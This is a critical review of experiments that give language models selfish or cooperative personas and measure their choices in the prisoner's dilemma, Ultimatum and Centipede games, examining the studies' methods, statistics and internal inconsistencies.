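Suzuki and Arita (2024), in *An evolutionary model of personality traits related to cooperative behavior*, included descriptions that mixed selfishness and cooperation. They started with seven sentences of about ten words each, written by ChatGPT and ranging from selfish to cooperative. A typical mixed description is "Open to team efforts, but self-interest frequently overrides collective goals."

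Suzuki and Arita gave each one-sentence persona description to the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and asked for its next move in a prisoner's dilemma. For each description, they tested all 16 possible histories of the last two rounds, 50 times each. On average, the model cooperated about 10% of the time with the most selfish description and about 70% with the most cooperative one. With balanced descriptions, the rates were intermediate and the model's answers varied more between repetitions. With every description, the model tended to cooperate more when the history contained more cooperation.

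The model's probability of cooperating changed by degrees across the descriptions, but the experiment tested only one model and held the partner's past moves fixed. The temperature was 0.9, so some of the variation probably comes from random sampling. The model could write only eight tokens per answer, and if ten attempts produced no clear choice, the program picked a move at random. If the mixed descriptions caused more unclear answers than the extreme ones, these random moves would have pushed the cooperation rates for the mixed descriptions towards 50%. The experiment also used only one sentence for each of the seven degrees of selfishness, and these sentences differed in wording as well as degree.

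In the second part of the experiment, Suzuki and Arita let the descriptions evolve. To save computing time, they asked the model only once about each history for a new description and stored the answer. If a description led the model to cooperate half the time after some history, every agent with that description now either always cooperated after that history or never did. The intermediate probabilities disappeared, but descriptions could still differ in how many histories they answered with cooperation, as these four from one run show:

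| Description | Histories followed by cooperation, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| "Pursues personal gain consistently, neglecting mutual or group benefits entirely." | 1 |
| "Prioritizes personal growth, team achievements take a backseat." | 6 |
| "Prioritizes collective achievements, personal growth ensues." | 8 |
| "Prioritizes growth and mutual wins through synergetic collaboration." | 11 |

An agent with the second description is therefore moderately selfish in the sense that it defects in more situations. It responds to each situation the same way every time, except for a 5% chance of playing the wrong move, which Suzuki and Arita added as noise.

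Each population had 30 agents, which all played each other for 20 rounds. Agents with higher payoffs had more offspring, and occasionally the model rewrote an offspring's description to sound slightly more selfish or more cooperative. After 1,000 generations and 15 runs, the average cooperation rate was 31%. In one run, the rate stayed near 5% until about generation 300, rose to 55% by generation 350, reached 75% around generation 850 and then fell to 15% within about 50 generations.

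Some descriptions that mixed selfish and cooperative traits produced agents that were good at exploiting others. Agents whose descriptions contained the word "caring" were among the most successful at defecting against a cooperator, which Suzuki and Arita trace to sentences such as "Prioritizes personal growth and recognition, genuinely caring for others' feelings." An experimenter who wanted a moderately selfish agent might choose such a sentence and get an agent that cooperates just enough to be trusted. It is unclear how much of this came from the meaning of the words, because each strategy was drawn at random only once and then spread with its description.

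### Agreeableness at its extremes

Sakai and colleagues used newer models and a numerical scale. They first had GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-5 each fill in a Big Five questionnaire 20 times. On a scale from 1 to 5, the models scored between 4.24 and 4.27 for agreeableness, compared with 3.66 in a human sample. Each model then played 100 ten-round games against each of five scripted partners. One partner always cooperated, one always defected, one chose at random, one played tit-for-tat, and one played grim trigger, which cooperates until the other player defects and then always defects.

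Telling the models their own measured personality scores made them more cooperative, mainly towards partners that did not reliably cooperate. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o cooperated significantly more with the constant defector and the random partner, and earned less as a result. GPT-5 was more selective. Without a personality profile, it often cooperated with a cooperative partner for nine rounds and then defected in the last, when the partner could no longer retaliate. With the profile, its cooperation with these partners rose to nearly 100%, so much of the profile's effect on GPT-5 may have come from removing this last-round defection.

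When Sakai and colleagues then changed one trait at a time to a score of 1 or 5, agreeableness had the largest effect in all three models. At a score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cooperated 0% of the time with all five partners, and GPT-3.5-turbo cooperated less with every partner. Extraversion had the second-largest effect in GPT-3.5-turbo, where a score of 1 also reduced cooperation. In GPT-5, most of the other traits also had statistically significant but much smaller effects.

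Sakai and colleagues conclude that a personality prompt biases behaviour without fully determining it, because their agents adjusted to their partners. This fits the agents with high agreeableness, but at a score of 1, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected in every round regardless of partner. Against tit-for-tat, this didn't even serve their own interests. With the standard payoffs, constant defection earns 14 points over ten rounds, while cooperating nine times before defecting once earns 32. The prompt told the agents to collect as many points as possible in the long run, so the persona seems to have overridden that instruction. Sakai and colleagues also write that their models showed no clearly exploitative behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with agents that always defected against a partner that always cooperated.

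The wording of the persona may explain why it was so powerful. As the prompts published by Sakai and colleagues show, a number never appeared alone. The program added a sentence that depended on the range in which the score fell. For agreeableness, these sentences were roughly as follows:

| Score | Description in the prompt | Scores that agents received |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0–1.5 | Highly competitive, confrontational and self-interested | 1 |
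| 1.5–2.5 | Competitive and generally self-interested | none |
| 2.5–3.5 | Balances cooperation and self-advocacy | none |
| 3.5–4.5 | Generally cooperative and trusting | 4.24 to 4.27 |
| 4.5–5.0 | Highly cooperative and trusting | 5 |

No agent played with the second or third description, so the experiment leaves out the range between strong selfishness and general cooperativeness. GPT-5's cooperation rate with a tit-for-tat partner was 0% at a score of 1 and nearly 100% at 4.27, but the experiment doesn't show whether cooperation rises steadily or jumps between those scores.

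The middle description, which tells an agent to balance cooperation and self-advocacy, could also lead it to play tit-for-tat. The agent would then look highly agreeable with a cooperative partner and highly selfish with a defecting one, and its cooperation rate would seem moderate only when averaged over both partners. Running the two missing descriptions against each partner separately would show whether this happens.

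Comparing scores on either side of a boundary between sentences could help separate the effect of the number from the effect of the words. Scores of 2.4 and 2.6 are almost the same but come with different sentences, while 2.6 and 3.4 share a sentence. If behaviour changes between 2.4 and 2.6 but not between 2.6 and 3.4, the models are responding to the sentences, and the numerical scale has just five levels in practice.

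There is some evidence that cooperation varies by degree at the top of the agreeableness scale. When agreeableness rose from the measured score of 4.27 to 5, GPT-4o cooperated significantly more with the constant defector and the random partner, but not with the other three. Its cooperation rate with the constant defector was zero at the lowest score, higher at 4.27 and highest at 5. With partners that cooperate, the rate at 4.27 was already so high that it had little room to rise, so an experiment with only those partners could easily have missed the effect of the last step.

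### Models that cooperate whatever the persona

Selfish personas clearly reduced cooperation in the experiments so far, but in *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal*, Leon, Rodrigues and colleagues (2026) found a much weaker effect in some small open models. Split or Steal is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the players talk before each choice between splitting (cooperating) and stealing (defecting). The payoffs were the standard 5, 3, 1 and 0.

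Leon and colleagues wrote 20 personas in Portuguese, each with a name, an age and a short life story. For example, Pedro is a car salesman who is friendly but always thinking of his own gain, Hugo retaliates if someone betrays him, and Beatriz forgives easily. Each persona played one 15-round session with each of four models at each of two temperatures, 0.3 and 0.7, for a total of 160 sessions. The choices to split or steal, however, used a temperature of zero. The partner was always GPT-4.1 mini, with a prompt that specified how it should talk but gave it no strategy.

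Both players chose to split in about 74% of rounds, and one exploited the other in fewer than 11%. Phi4 and Ministral 3 almost always cooperated at both temperatures, and split in every round of most sessions. The two Gemma models varied more and sometimes played tit-for-tat or grim trigger.

Leon and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 rate the personas on the Big Five traits and sorted them into five groups. Prosocial and principled personas were the most cooperative. The "analytical" group exploited its partners most often, even more than the self-interested group did. It contained only two personas, an emotionally detached woman and a man who loves risk, who together played just 16 sessions, so this ranking could easily change with a few more personas. The result also shows that a persona can lead to selfish choices without mentioning selfishness.

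A strong cooperative default is only one possible explanation for the stability of phi4 and Ministral 3. At a temperature of zero, a selfish persona could reduce the probability of splitting from 95% to 55% without changing any choices. This effect would show up only in the action probabilities.

The conversation may also have helped. Ministral's agents often announced their decision at the end of their messages, which gave the partner information it should not have had and may have influenced its reply. Leon and colleagues list this as a limitation.

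Finally, the partner gave most agents little reason to behave differently. Leon and colleagues measure retaliation as the share of the partner's steals that the agent answers by stealing in the next round, and forgiveness as the share it answers by splitting. The two shares add up to one, and both are undefined if the partner never steals. The rarest outcome was the partner stealing from an agent that had split. Hugo and Beatriz have opposite reactions to betrayal, but with a partner that always splits, both could split 15 times and still follow their descriptions exactly. Leon and colleagues recommend giving the partner a fixed cooperative, reciprocal or competitive strategy in future runs. For example, a partner scripted to steal in the fifth round would give every persona the same betrayal to respond to.

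## Five levels of selfishness in the Ultimatum Game

Ferraz and colleagues gave 17 open models the same five descriptions, ranging from fair-minded to ruthless, and each model made 2,000 decisions per role at every level. Their agents play a single round with an anonymous stranger, so retaliation can't affect the results as it does in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. By contrast, Suzuki and Arita tried their seven descriptions on only one model, and Sakai and colleagues didn't test the middle of their agreeableness scale.

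### The game and the five descriptions

In this version of the Ultimatum Game, the proposer had €40 to divide and could propose either a fair split (€20 each) or a selfish one (€32 for the proposer and €8 for the responder). Responders always faced the selfish proposal and could accept or reject it. If they rejected it, both players got nothing.

The five levels are based on the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. *The Dark Core of Personality* (Moshagen, Hilbig and Zettler, 2018) proposed D as the common core of "dark" traits such as narcissism. Its definition covers both people who disregard others' losses and those who cause them out of malice. These motives lead to the same choice in many games, but they can lead to different choices in the Ultimatum Game. If the proposer offers €8 and keeps €32, a responder who only wants money accepts, while one who wants to hurt the proposer can reject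 the offer so that both get nothing.

| Level | Main content of the description |
|---|---|
| D1 | Rarely harms others and puts "fairness and cooperation over personal gain" |
| D2 | Sometimes self-interested, but "generally cautious about harming others" |
| D3 | Balances its own interests with others', and occasionally maximises its own utility "even if it costs others" |
| D4 | Tends to put its own gain first and will "manipulate or exploit others when necessary" |
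| D5 | Ruthless, and "may even derive satisfaction from the suffering of others" |

Each prompt also stated the level as a number on a scale from 1 to 5. The number and the words always changed together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

The models had between 1 and 20 billion parameters and included versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek. For each model and role, 1,000 agents played at each level at a temperature of 0.2 and another 1,000 at 0.8. A sixth group had no persona. The agents with personas made about 170,000 decisions per role, but each "agent" was a single call to a model. All agents at a level received the same description and the same game, so those with the same model and temperature could differ only through random sampling. With this many calls, each model's rate can be estimated precisely, but we can't tell whether another description of moderate selfishness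 would produce the same rate.

### Equal steps in meaning, unequal steps in behaviour

Proposers made fewer fair offers at each successive level. The table compares the size of each drop with the distance in meaning between neighbouring descriptions, which Ferraz and colleagues measured with embeddings. (The D4 rate is the average of the published rates for the two temperatures.)

| Level | Fair offers | Change from previous level, in points | Distance in meaning from previous level |
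|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 91.2% | – | – |
| D2 | 77.3% | −13.9 | 0.189 |
| D3 | 42.2% | −35.1 | 0.191 |
| D4 | 17.9% | −24.3 | 0.224 |
| D5 | 16.8% | −1.1 | 0.202 |

The differences in meaning between levels are similar in size, but they had very different effects on behaviour. The step from D2 to D3 reduced fair offers by 35 points, while the step from D4 to D5, a slightly larger change in meaning, reduced them by only 1.

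The embedding check is also flawed. Ferraz and colleagues measured how far each description was from D1, and the rank correlation between this distance and the level was 0.90. A perfect ordering of the five levels would give 1, while 0.90 means that two neighbouring levels are swapped. This is not very surprising, because an embedding can reflect a difference in topic or tone as easily as a difference in selfishness.

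The last step, from D4 to D5, may have had little effect because an 80:20 split was the most selfish offer available, so a ruthless agent and a merely exploitative one had to make the same choice. At both levels, 12 of the 17 models made that offer more than 99% of the time.

Without a persona, agents made fair offers about 70% of the time, which puts the average default between D2 and D3. This rate comes from comparing the journal article with the working paper, whose overall total includes these agents. However, these agents were told to base their choice "only on expected acceptance and payoff", and an instruction to think about payoffs may well make a model less generous than no instruction would.

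### The comparison with people

The human data come from 4,166 people in a study by the psychologists Hilbig and Thielmann. The participants had come to a website that offers free assessments of D, and they first answered a 70-item questionnaire that measures it. About half then played as proposers and half as responders, with the same options as the models. The €40 was imaginary.

Ferraz and colleagues sorted these people into five groups by score. Among proposers, 90.0% of the lowest-scoring group made the fair offer, compared with 34.4% of the highest-scoring group. The rate of fair offers fell by about 74 percentage points for the models and about 56 for the people, so Ferraz and colleagues conclude that the models' response was 34% steeper.

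This comparison assumes that each group of people matches the prompt with the same number, but the data don't establish that. The top group had the highest scores in the sample, but its members may have been much less ruthless than the character in the D5 prompt. A steeper decline among models could mean that the prompts cover a wider range of selfishness than the people did.

The human groups also can't have been equal in size. Overall, 80.8% of human proposers were fair, so if no group exceeded the lowest-scoring group's 90%, the highest-scoring group contained at most about a sixth of the proposers. Models made fair offers 49.1% of the time across all five levels, but this rate depends on the paper's decision to weight the levels equally, which gave two fifths of the model agents a D4 or D5 persona. The 32-point gap is therefore weak evidence for Ferraz and colleagues' reading that models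 are more selfish to begin with.

### Inside the proposers' average

The working-paper version by Ferraz and colleagues makes it possible to check whether the proposers' average hides abrupt switches in individual models, because it reports the first level at which each model made fair offers less than half the time. Two models were already below half at D1, five fell below it at D4, and three never did. The paper gives the average for the 14 models that did switch as 2.93, which implies two at D2 and five at D3. (Both versions also state that all 14 had switched by D3, which is incompatible with five switching at D4.)

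Suppose now that each model was always fair before its switching level and always selfish from that level on. The average would then look like this:

| | D1 | D2 | D3 | D4 | D5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models switching at this level | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Fair offers if all models switched completely | 88% | 76% | 47% | 18% | 18% |
| Fair offers observed | 91% | 77% | 42% | 18% | 17% |

Seventeen models with no intermediate behaviour would reproduce the observed curve to within 5 points. So the curve is not evidence that the typical model responds by degrees, although the working paper describes proposers as showing "graded, dose-response relationships" with D.

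The match alone doesn't prove that the models did switch completely. Better evidence comes from how Ferraz and colleagues divide up the variance in individual choices:

| Source of variance | Proposers | Responders |
|---|---|---|
| Level of D | 37.1% | 4.0% |
| Model | 23.1% | 42.0% |
| Interaction of level and model | 22.1% | 26.0% |
| Remainder | 17.7% | 28.0% |

The interaction measures how much the level's effect differs between models. The remainder is almost entirely variation between agents with the same model and prompt, since temperature had a negligible effect. This variation makes up about 18% of the variance. If every model had followed the average curve, with fair offers at 91%, 77%, 42%, 18% and 17%, the level would still have explained 37% of the variance, but variation between identical agents would have made up the other 63%. The 18% figure would result if agents made fair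 offers half the time in about 15 of the 85 combinations of model and level, and always made the same offer within each of the other 70.

Most of the 17 models went from nearly always fair at D1 to nearly always selfish at D4, three steps along the ladder. Two models were mostly selfish even at D1, including Gemma 3 1B, which made fair offers only 2.1% of the time overall. The average rate of fair offers at D1 could therefore reach 91.2% only if the other 15 models were fair about 99% of the time. Twelve models were selfish more than 99% of the time at D4 and D5, and at least ten of them must be among those 15.

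Some behaviour was intermediate. Eight models were still fair more than half the time at D3, and their rates must have averaged 90% or less to produce the average of 42.2%. The three models that never fell below half (DeepSeek 1.5B, Dolphin 3 and Llama 3.2) may also have responded gradually, within a narrow range near the fair end. Ferraz and colleagues rank these three as the most human-like proposers. The ranking takes account of each model's overall rate of fair offers, and since 81% of people made the fair offer, it favours models that stay fair at most levels.

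The correlation between selfishness level and fair offers was negative in all 17 models and ranged from −0.04 to −0.87. Ferraz and colleagues report that the models with the strongest correlations were always fair at low levels and always selfish at high ones. This is consistent with the −0.87, because a complete switch between D2 and D3, or between D3 and D4, gives −0.866, the strongest correlation possible between a two-option choice and five equally common levels.

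They also suggest that weaker correlations reflect more gradual behaviour, which doesn't follow. A model whose fair offers fell evenly from 100% to 75, 50, 25 and 0% would have a correlation of −0.71, and so would one that switched completely from fair to unfair offers between D1 and D2. The weakest correlations probably belong to models that hardly responded to the prompted level of selfishness. Gemma 3 1B made so few fair offers that its correlation had to be weak, however those offers were distributed across the levels.

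### Two larger models and a two-way choice

Ferraz and colleagues also ran a smaller test with GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, two proprietary OpenAI models, with 200 decisions per model in each role. As proposers, both made the fair offer every time at D1 and D2 and never at D3, D4 or D5. If the decisions were spread evenly, each level had only 40 per model, so a true rate of a few per cent could look like zero. The change from D2 to D3 is still sharp, but Ferraz and colleagues tested no descriptions between those levels, so it is unclear how the models would behave there.

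Both models treated D3 as a selfish persona, even though its description begins by saying that the agent balances its own interests with those of others. A simple explanation is that the agent could offer only €20 or €8 of the €40, so it couldn't make a moderately selfish offer such as €14. It also couldn't be selfish "occasionally", as the D3 description says, because it makes only one decision and remembers nothing. Every copy of the agent makes the same choice unless random sampling varies it.

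A complete switch is also what an agent with a consistent preference would produce. Suppose it has a social value orientation of θ degrees, expects the responder to accept the selfish offer with probability $q$, and is sure that the responder would accept the fair one. Using the same utility rule as for the prisoner's dilemma, the fair offer is better when

$$20\cos\theta + 20\sin\theta > q\,(32\cos\theta + 8\sin\theta), \quad\text{that is, when}\quad \tan\theta > \frac{8q-5}{5-2q}$$

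An agent certain of acceptance switches at 45°, and one that expects an 80% chance of acceptance switches at 22.4°. If the chance is below 62.5%, even a purely selfish agent does better with the fair offer. Models with different expectations could therefore switch at different levels of D even if they understood the five descriptions identically. The prompt told agents to make their own assumptions about what the other player would accept, but Ferraz and colleagues didn't ask for those assumptions separately.

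Expectations matter in other tests of this game. Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How does AI Distribute the pie?*, found that models' behaviour depended on the stakes and on whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some models made very generous offers that reflected the risk of rejection. BFI's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a brief on the same research, sorts the behaviour into three modes: payoff-maximising, human-like and altruistic. In the altruistic mode, a proposer gives away considerably more than half. A proposer limited to 50:50 or 80:20 can't make such an offer, and its choice doesn't show whether it is cautious or kind.

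### Responders

Responders showed no such decline. They accepted the selfish offer 68.9% of the time at D1, about 78% at D2 (implied by the overall rate of 80.0%), 91.6% at D3, 85.9% at D4 and 75.4% at D5. Ferraz and colleagues conclude that personality prompts changed how models proposed but not how they responded.

That is true of the average, but not of every model. Five models accepted every time at every level. Another five rejected the offer more often than not at D1, but at least some of them accepted much more often at D3. For the overall average to reach 91.6% there, those five must have averaged at least 71% acceptance, even if every other model always accepted. Qwen 2.5 moved the other way, from mostly accepting at low levels to mostly rejecting at D4. These opposite shifts partly cancel out, which is why the level alone explains 4.0% of the variance in responders' choices while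 its interaction with the model explains 26.0%.

Of the two OpenAI models, GPT-5.1 accepted at every level, while GPT-4.1 switched between accepting and rejecting in no consistent order.

*Assessing Social Alignment* (2024), an earlier experiment with a finer scale, had similarly irregular results. It prompted responders with nine levels of agreeableness or openness and varied the size of the offer. Acceptance tended to rise with agreeableness, but only GPT-4's acceptance rate changed consistently from one level to the next.

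The utility rule makes a flat or irregular line less puzzling. Accepting €8 is worth 8 cos θ + 32 sin θ and rejecting it is worth nothing, so the agent should accept whenever its angle is above −14.0°. A generous agent accepts because both players gain, and a selfish one because €8 is better than nothing. Acceptance therefore can't show how selfish an agent is over most of the range the five prompts were meant to cover.

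An agent does have a reason to reject an offer if it cares about equality, wants to punish unfairness, or wants to harm the proposer. The D1 description mentions fairness and the D5 description mentions pleasure in others' suffering, while D3 and D4 include neither. If some models followed these phrases, acceptance would be lowest at the two ends and highest in the middle, as it was. This explanation comes after the fact, but it is easy to test by removing the phrase about suffering from D5. Another test would use a game that Ferraz and colleagues mention, in which a selfish responder could reduce the proposer's payoff without losing any money.

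### What high-scoring people do

Ferraz and colleagues contradict themselves about the human responders. They write in their introduction and their description of the benchmark that people with high D scores are more willing to accept unfair offers, but they write in their review of earlier work and their results that such people reject more offers.

The human data support the second version. Hilbig and Thielmann counted acceptance as the prosocial choice, and each one-standard-deviation increase in D multiplied the odds of acceptance by 0.40. The human acceptance rate fell by 75.9 points from the lowest-scoring group to the highest under Ferraz and colleagues' own grouping.

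The error affects one of the paper's four hypotheses, which predicts that models will accept more unfair offers at higher levels of D, "as observed in humans". People in the study with higher D accepted fewer. The models' acceptance increased slightly overall (odds ratio 1.20), which matches the hypothesis but is the opposite of the human result.

### Reasons that change while choices stay the same

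Each agent had to justify its decision in one or two sentences. Ferraz and colleagues counted common words in these justifications. From D1 to D5, the share containing "fairness" fell from 89% to 9% and the share containing "cooperation" fell from 62% to 0.2%, while the share containing "gain" rose from 30% to 73%. These trends appeared among both proposers and responders, although responders' acceptance rates followed no such trend.

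For proposers, the frequency of self-interested language at each level correlated with the rate of selfish offers at 0.89. For responders, the correlation between language and decisions was only 0.37, because acceptance rose and then fell while the language kept changing in one direction. Ferraz and colleagues infer that the models process the persona and reason accordingly, but that something in their training prevents this reasoning from affecting the decision.

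The order of the output weakens this inference. The prompt required agents to give their decision before their justification, so the justification can't have guided the choice. The prompt also told agents to base the justification on their personality traits. A model could do this by repeating words from its description, and the D1 description contains both "fairness" and "cooperation" while the D5 description contains neither. The word counts would then partly measure how closely the model copied its prompt.

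Different reasons can support the same decision. A D1 agent might accept €8 because it prefers cooperation to conflict, and a D5 agent might accept it because it wants the money, without either contradicting itself. An agent's reasons would conflict with its choice if they supported the option it didn't choose, for example if it argued for punishing greed and then accepted the greedy offer. Word frequencies can't identify such cases, but a reader or another model could check the justifications one by one.

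### Why proposers and responders might differ

The human results cast doubt on Ferraz and colleagues' main explanation, that personality has less influence when payoffs are explicit. A responder compares €8 with nothing, while a proposer has to guess what the other player will accept. But people faced the same choice between €8 and nothing, and D still affected their decisions more when they were responders than when they were proposers. Ferraz and colleagues also predict stronger personality effects in the dictator game, which they class as ambiguous, although a dictator knows exactly what each choice will pay.

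Ferraz and colleagues tested the role of the prompt by rewriting the descriptions for five of the models so that each level referred directly to the decision. In the new D1 description, responders feel compelled to respond to unfair treatment "even if it costs you", and in the new D5 description, €8 is "objectively better" than nothing. The average correlation between level and acceptance rose from −0.29 to +0.46. (The paper gives the change as 0.65, but the averages differ by 0.75.) Among proposers, the correlation between level and fair offers went from −0.57 to −0.70.

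Responders can follow a persona when its description connects to their decision, even when the payoffs are spelled out more clearly than before. But the new descriptions come close to specifying the action. At D1, the proposer's version includes the phrase "offering a 50:50 split feels right". A model that follows such a prompt may be obeying an instruction about one game rather than applying a general level of selfishness.

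The new prompts also moved the responders further from human behaviour. With the original prompts, these five models had shown a correlation of −0.29, very close to the human correlation of −0.31. Ferraz and colleagues see a trade-off between responding to the persona and resembling people. A simpler explanation is that they wrote the descriptions of the high levels for someone who accepts any money offered, in line with their mistaken hypothesis. If the D5 description had told responders to relish the proposer's loss, acceptance might well have fallen.

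Ferraz and colleagues suggest that acceptance dropped at D4 and D5 because safety training makes models resist extremely selfish personas. If so, proposers should have resisted too, but most models made the selfish offer almost every time at those levels. It is also unclear why resisting a selfish persona would lead a model to reject €8, since rejection costs the other player €32. Llama 2 Uncensored, a version meant to have fewer trained refusals, had the lowest acceptance rate overall, at 19.6%.

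A more ordinary explanation for the difference between the roles may be that only the proposer's prompt included a sample answer. In the full prompts in Ferraz and colleagues' working paper, the proposer's prompt ends with an answer in which the agent chooses option A and explains that its low D-Factor makes it value fairness. Proposers saw this sample at every level, so a model with a high level only had to infer the opposite. The sample may therefore explain part of the proposers' strong response to D, and rerunning the proposers without it would show how much.

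## Human preference profiles in the Centipede Game

Ferraz and colleagues wrote their five descriptions of selfishness themselves, so it is unclear which people, if any, each one matches. Saponara and colleagues based their personas on real people. They gave a model one participant's recorded choices about sharing points, asked it to make decisions in the Centipede Game, and compared its decisions with those of people who had played the same game.

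### The game

Two players, A and B, take turns deciding whether to stop the game or pass. The player who stops gets 75% of a pot and the other gets 25%. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 with every pass.

| Turn | Who decides | A's points if the game stops here | B's points if the game stops here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 30 | 10 |
| 2 | B | 20 | 60 |
| 3 | A | 90 | 30 |
| 4 | B | 40 | 120 |
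| 5 | A | 150 | 50 |
| 6 | B | 60 | 180 |

The game has two versions, which differ only in what happens if B passes on turn 6. In the zero-end version both players get nothing, and in the fair-end version each gets 140 points.

The standard game-theoretic solution uses backward induction, reasoning from the last turn to the first. On turn 6, B earns more by stopping in either version (180 points instead of 0 or 140). If A expects this, A should stop on turn 5 and take 150 points, because passing would leave A with 60. B should then stop on turn 4 and take 120 points instead of 50. The same reasoning applies on every earlier turn, so A should stop on turn 1. The players then get 30 and 10 points, although they could have had 140 each in the fair-end version.

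In *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, McKelvey and Palfrey (1992) used real money to test the prediction that the first player stops at once, and found that people seldom do. According to EconPort, an online economics resource, the first player stopped at once in 7% of the four-move games and only 1% of the six-move games.

*The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) provides the human data for the comparison with language models. The study recruited 164 people for the zero-end game and 162 for the fair-end game. Each person completed the SVO Slider Measure, passed a comprehension test and then played two rounds with different partners. In the zero-end game, people became more likely to stop with each turn. In the fair-end game, the stopping rate stayed near 20%, and about a quarter of the games reached the equal split.

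SVO had a modest effect on how people played. If the equal split or zero payoff counts as turn 7, games ended on average on turn 2.92 when neither player was prosocial, 3.20 when one was, and 3.43 when both were.

### Recorded choices as a persona

Each system prompt contains one person's answers to the Slider Measure, with the resulting angle and category name. The human sample contained 56 different sets of answers.

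Saponara and colleagues wrote two versions of this prompt. In the participant version, the model is a participant in an experiment and makes the choice it prefers. In the predictor version, it is an expert who predicts what a participant with this record would choose. They added the second version because, if the prompt doesn't state an experiment's purpose, a model may make different assumptions about it under different conditions. Only the participant version assigns a persona, and a model could predict the behaviour of a moderately selfish person well but be unable to act as one.

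Saponara and colleagues tested eight models: GPT-5.1, three sizes of GPT-5.4, two sizes of Qwen3.5, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 4 31B. They asked each model about each of the six turns separately, rather than having it play against anyone, and recorded the probability of stopping.

This shows each model's full strategy, but some prompts describe a history that doesn't fit the agent's profile. On turn 5, the prompt states that the agent has already passed on turns 1 and 3, which a very selfish agent would never have done. A model might take that history as a sign that the agent is more cooperative than its profile suggests.

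### Default behaviour

Without a profile, most models were close to deterministic. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 4 31B stopped almost every time on most turns. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, and in the zero-end game it became likely to stop only in the second half. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released less than six months later, always stopped from turn 3 onwards. Most models also played the two versions similarly, whereas people clearly responded to the different endings.

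Saponara and colleagues suggest that GPT-5.4 may be less cooperative because OpenAI tried to reduce sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but they don't test this. Large changes between releases are common. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models in 38 games and found that cooperation fell from 50.3% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano. GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time in those tests, so its early stopping in the Centipede Game doesn't mean it is uncooperative in general.

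### The error against human data

To measure the effect of the profiles, Saponara and colleagues averaged each model's stopping probabilities over all 56 profiles, weighting each profile by how common it was among people. They then calculated the mean absolute error, the average gap over the six turns between the model's stopping probability and the rate at which people stopped.

| | Zero-end game | Fair-end game |
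|---|---|---|
| Average error by default | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Average error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |
| Error of an agent that flips a coin on every turn | about 0.17 | about 0.29 |

(The coin-flipper's errors follow from the published distribution of human outcomes.)

In the zero-end game, the coin-flipper still came closer to the human data than every model except Qwen3.5 27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. In the fair-end game, it beat only three models. The models did better against it there partly because its 50% stopping rate is far from the human rate of about 20%. An agent with no profile that stopped 20% of the time on every turn would have an error of about 0.04 in the fair-end game, although an experimenter would need the human data to choose that rate.

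In *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour across a wide range of tasks and populations, ten models also predicted the distribution of human answers less accurately than a uniform guess. But the best model closed about 40% of the gap between that guess and the human data.

The models that best matched the human results in the Centipede Game were Qwen3.5 27B in the zero-end game and GPT-5.4 Mini in the fair-end game, each with an error of about 0.1. But GPT-5.4 Mini was one of three models that usually failed the comprehension test. It almost always missed one question, about how many points B receives if B passes on turn 2 and A then stops. Human players had to pass this test before they could play, so GPT-5.4 Mini would probably not have qualified for the experiment.

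A model can also get a low error without graded behaviour. Suppose 30% of the profiles make a model stop on every turn and the other 70% make it pass on every turn. The weighted average is a 30% stopping rate on every turn, which gives an error of about 0.09 in the fair-end game and so matches people as closely as the best model did.

This example also shows a problem with how Saponara and colleagues calculate the average. If such agents played each other, 30% would stop on turn 1 and 30% on turn 2, but none would stop after that, because only agents that always pass would get a second turn. The human stopping rates reflect this selection because they count only the games that reached each turn, but the models' averages keep each profile's weight the same on all six turns. Selfish profiles therefore count fully on turn 5 even if their agents would almost certainly have stopped on turn 1.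 Reducing a profile's weight as its agents drop out would probably lower the models' later stopping rates, and could change which models beat the coin-flipper.

### Stopping rates at different angles

The average error says little about whether behaviour follows the angle in the prompt. To examine that, Saponara and colleagues fitted a logistic curve for each turn of each game, using the results of all eight models and both prompt versions:

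$$\Pr(\text{stop}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x)}}$$

Here $x$ is the SVO angle in degrees, and a negative $\beta_1$ means more prosocial profiles stop less often. The next table gives the stopping rates from the fitted curves at 8° (individualist) and 37° (prosocial), along with the human rates for everyone who reached that turn.

| Turn | Zero-end: people | Models at 8° | Models at 37° | Fair-end: people | Models at 8° | Models at 37° |
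|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 28% | 14% | 22% | 26% | 12% |
| 2 | 32% | 55% | 36% | 25% | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 48% | 74% | 50% | 18% | 70% | 35% |
| 4 | 58% | 64% | 58% | 20% | 54% | 39% |
| 5 | 60% | 85% | 76% | 27% | 75% | 44% |
| 6 | 88% | 90% | 93% | 11% | 54% | 33% |

The stopping rate falls with the angle on every turn except the last one of the zero-end game, where it rises slightly. A prosocial agent has even more reason to stop there than a selfish one, because passing leaves both players with nothing, while stopping gives the other player 60 points. The reversal also suggests that the models weren't simply associating prosocial profiles with passing. Judging by the curves, though, 7 to 10% of answers on this turn were to pass, which makes no sense for any of the profiles.

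The models probably responded to SVO more strongly than people do. According to the curves, a game between two agents at 8° would end on turn 2.2 on average, and a game between two at 37° on turn 3.2 (averaging the two versions). That difference is about twice the difference between human pairs with no prosocial player and human pairs with two. The comparison is rough because the human categories cover a range of angles.

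### What a consistent agent would do

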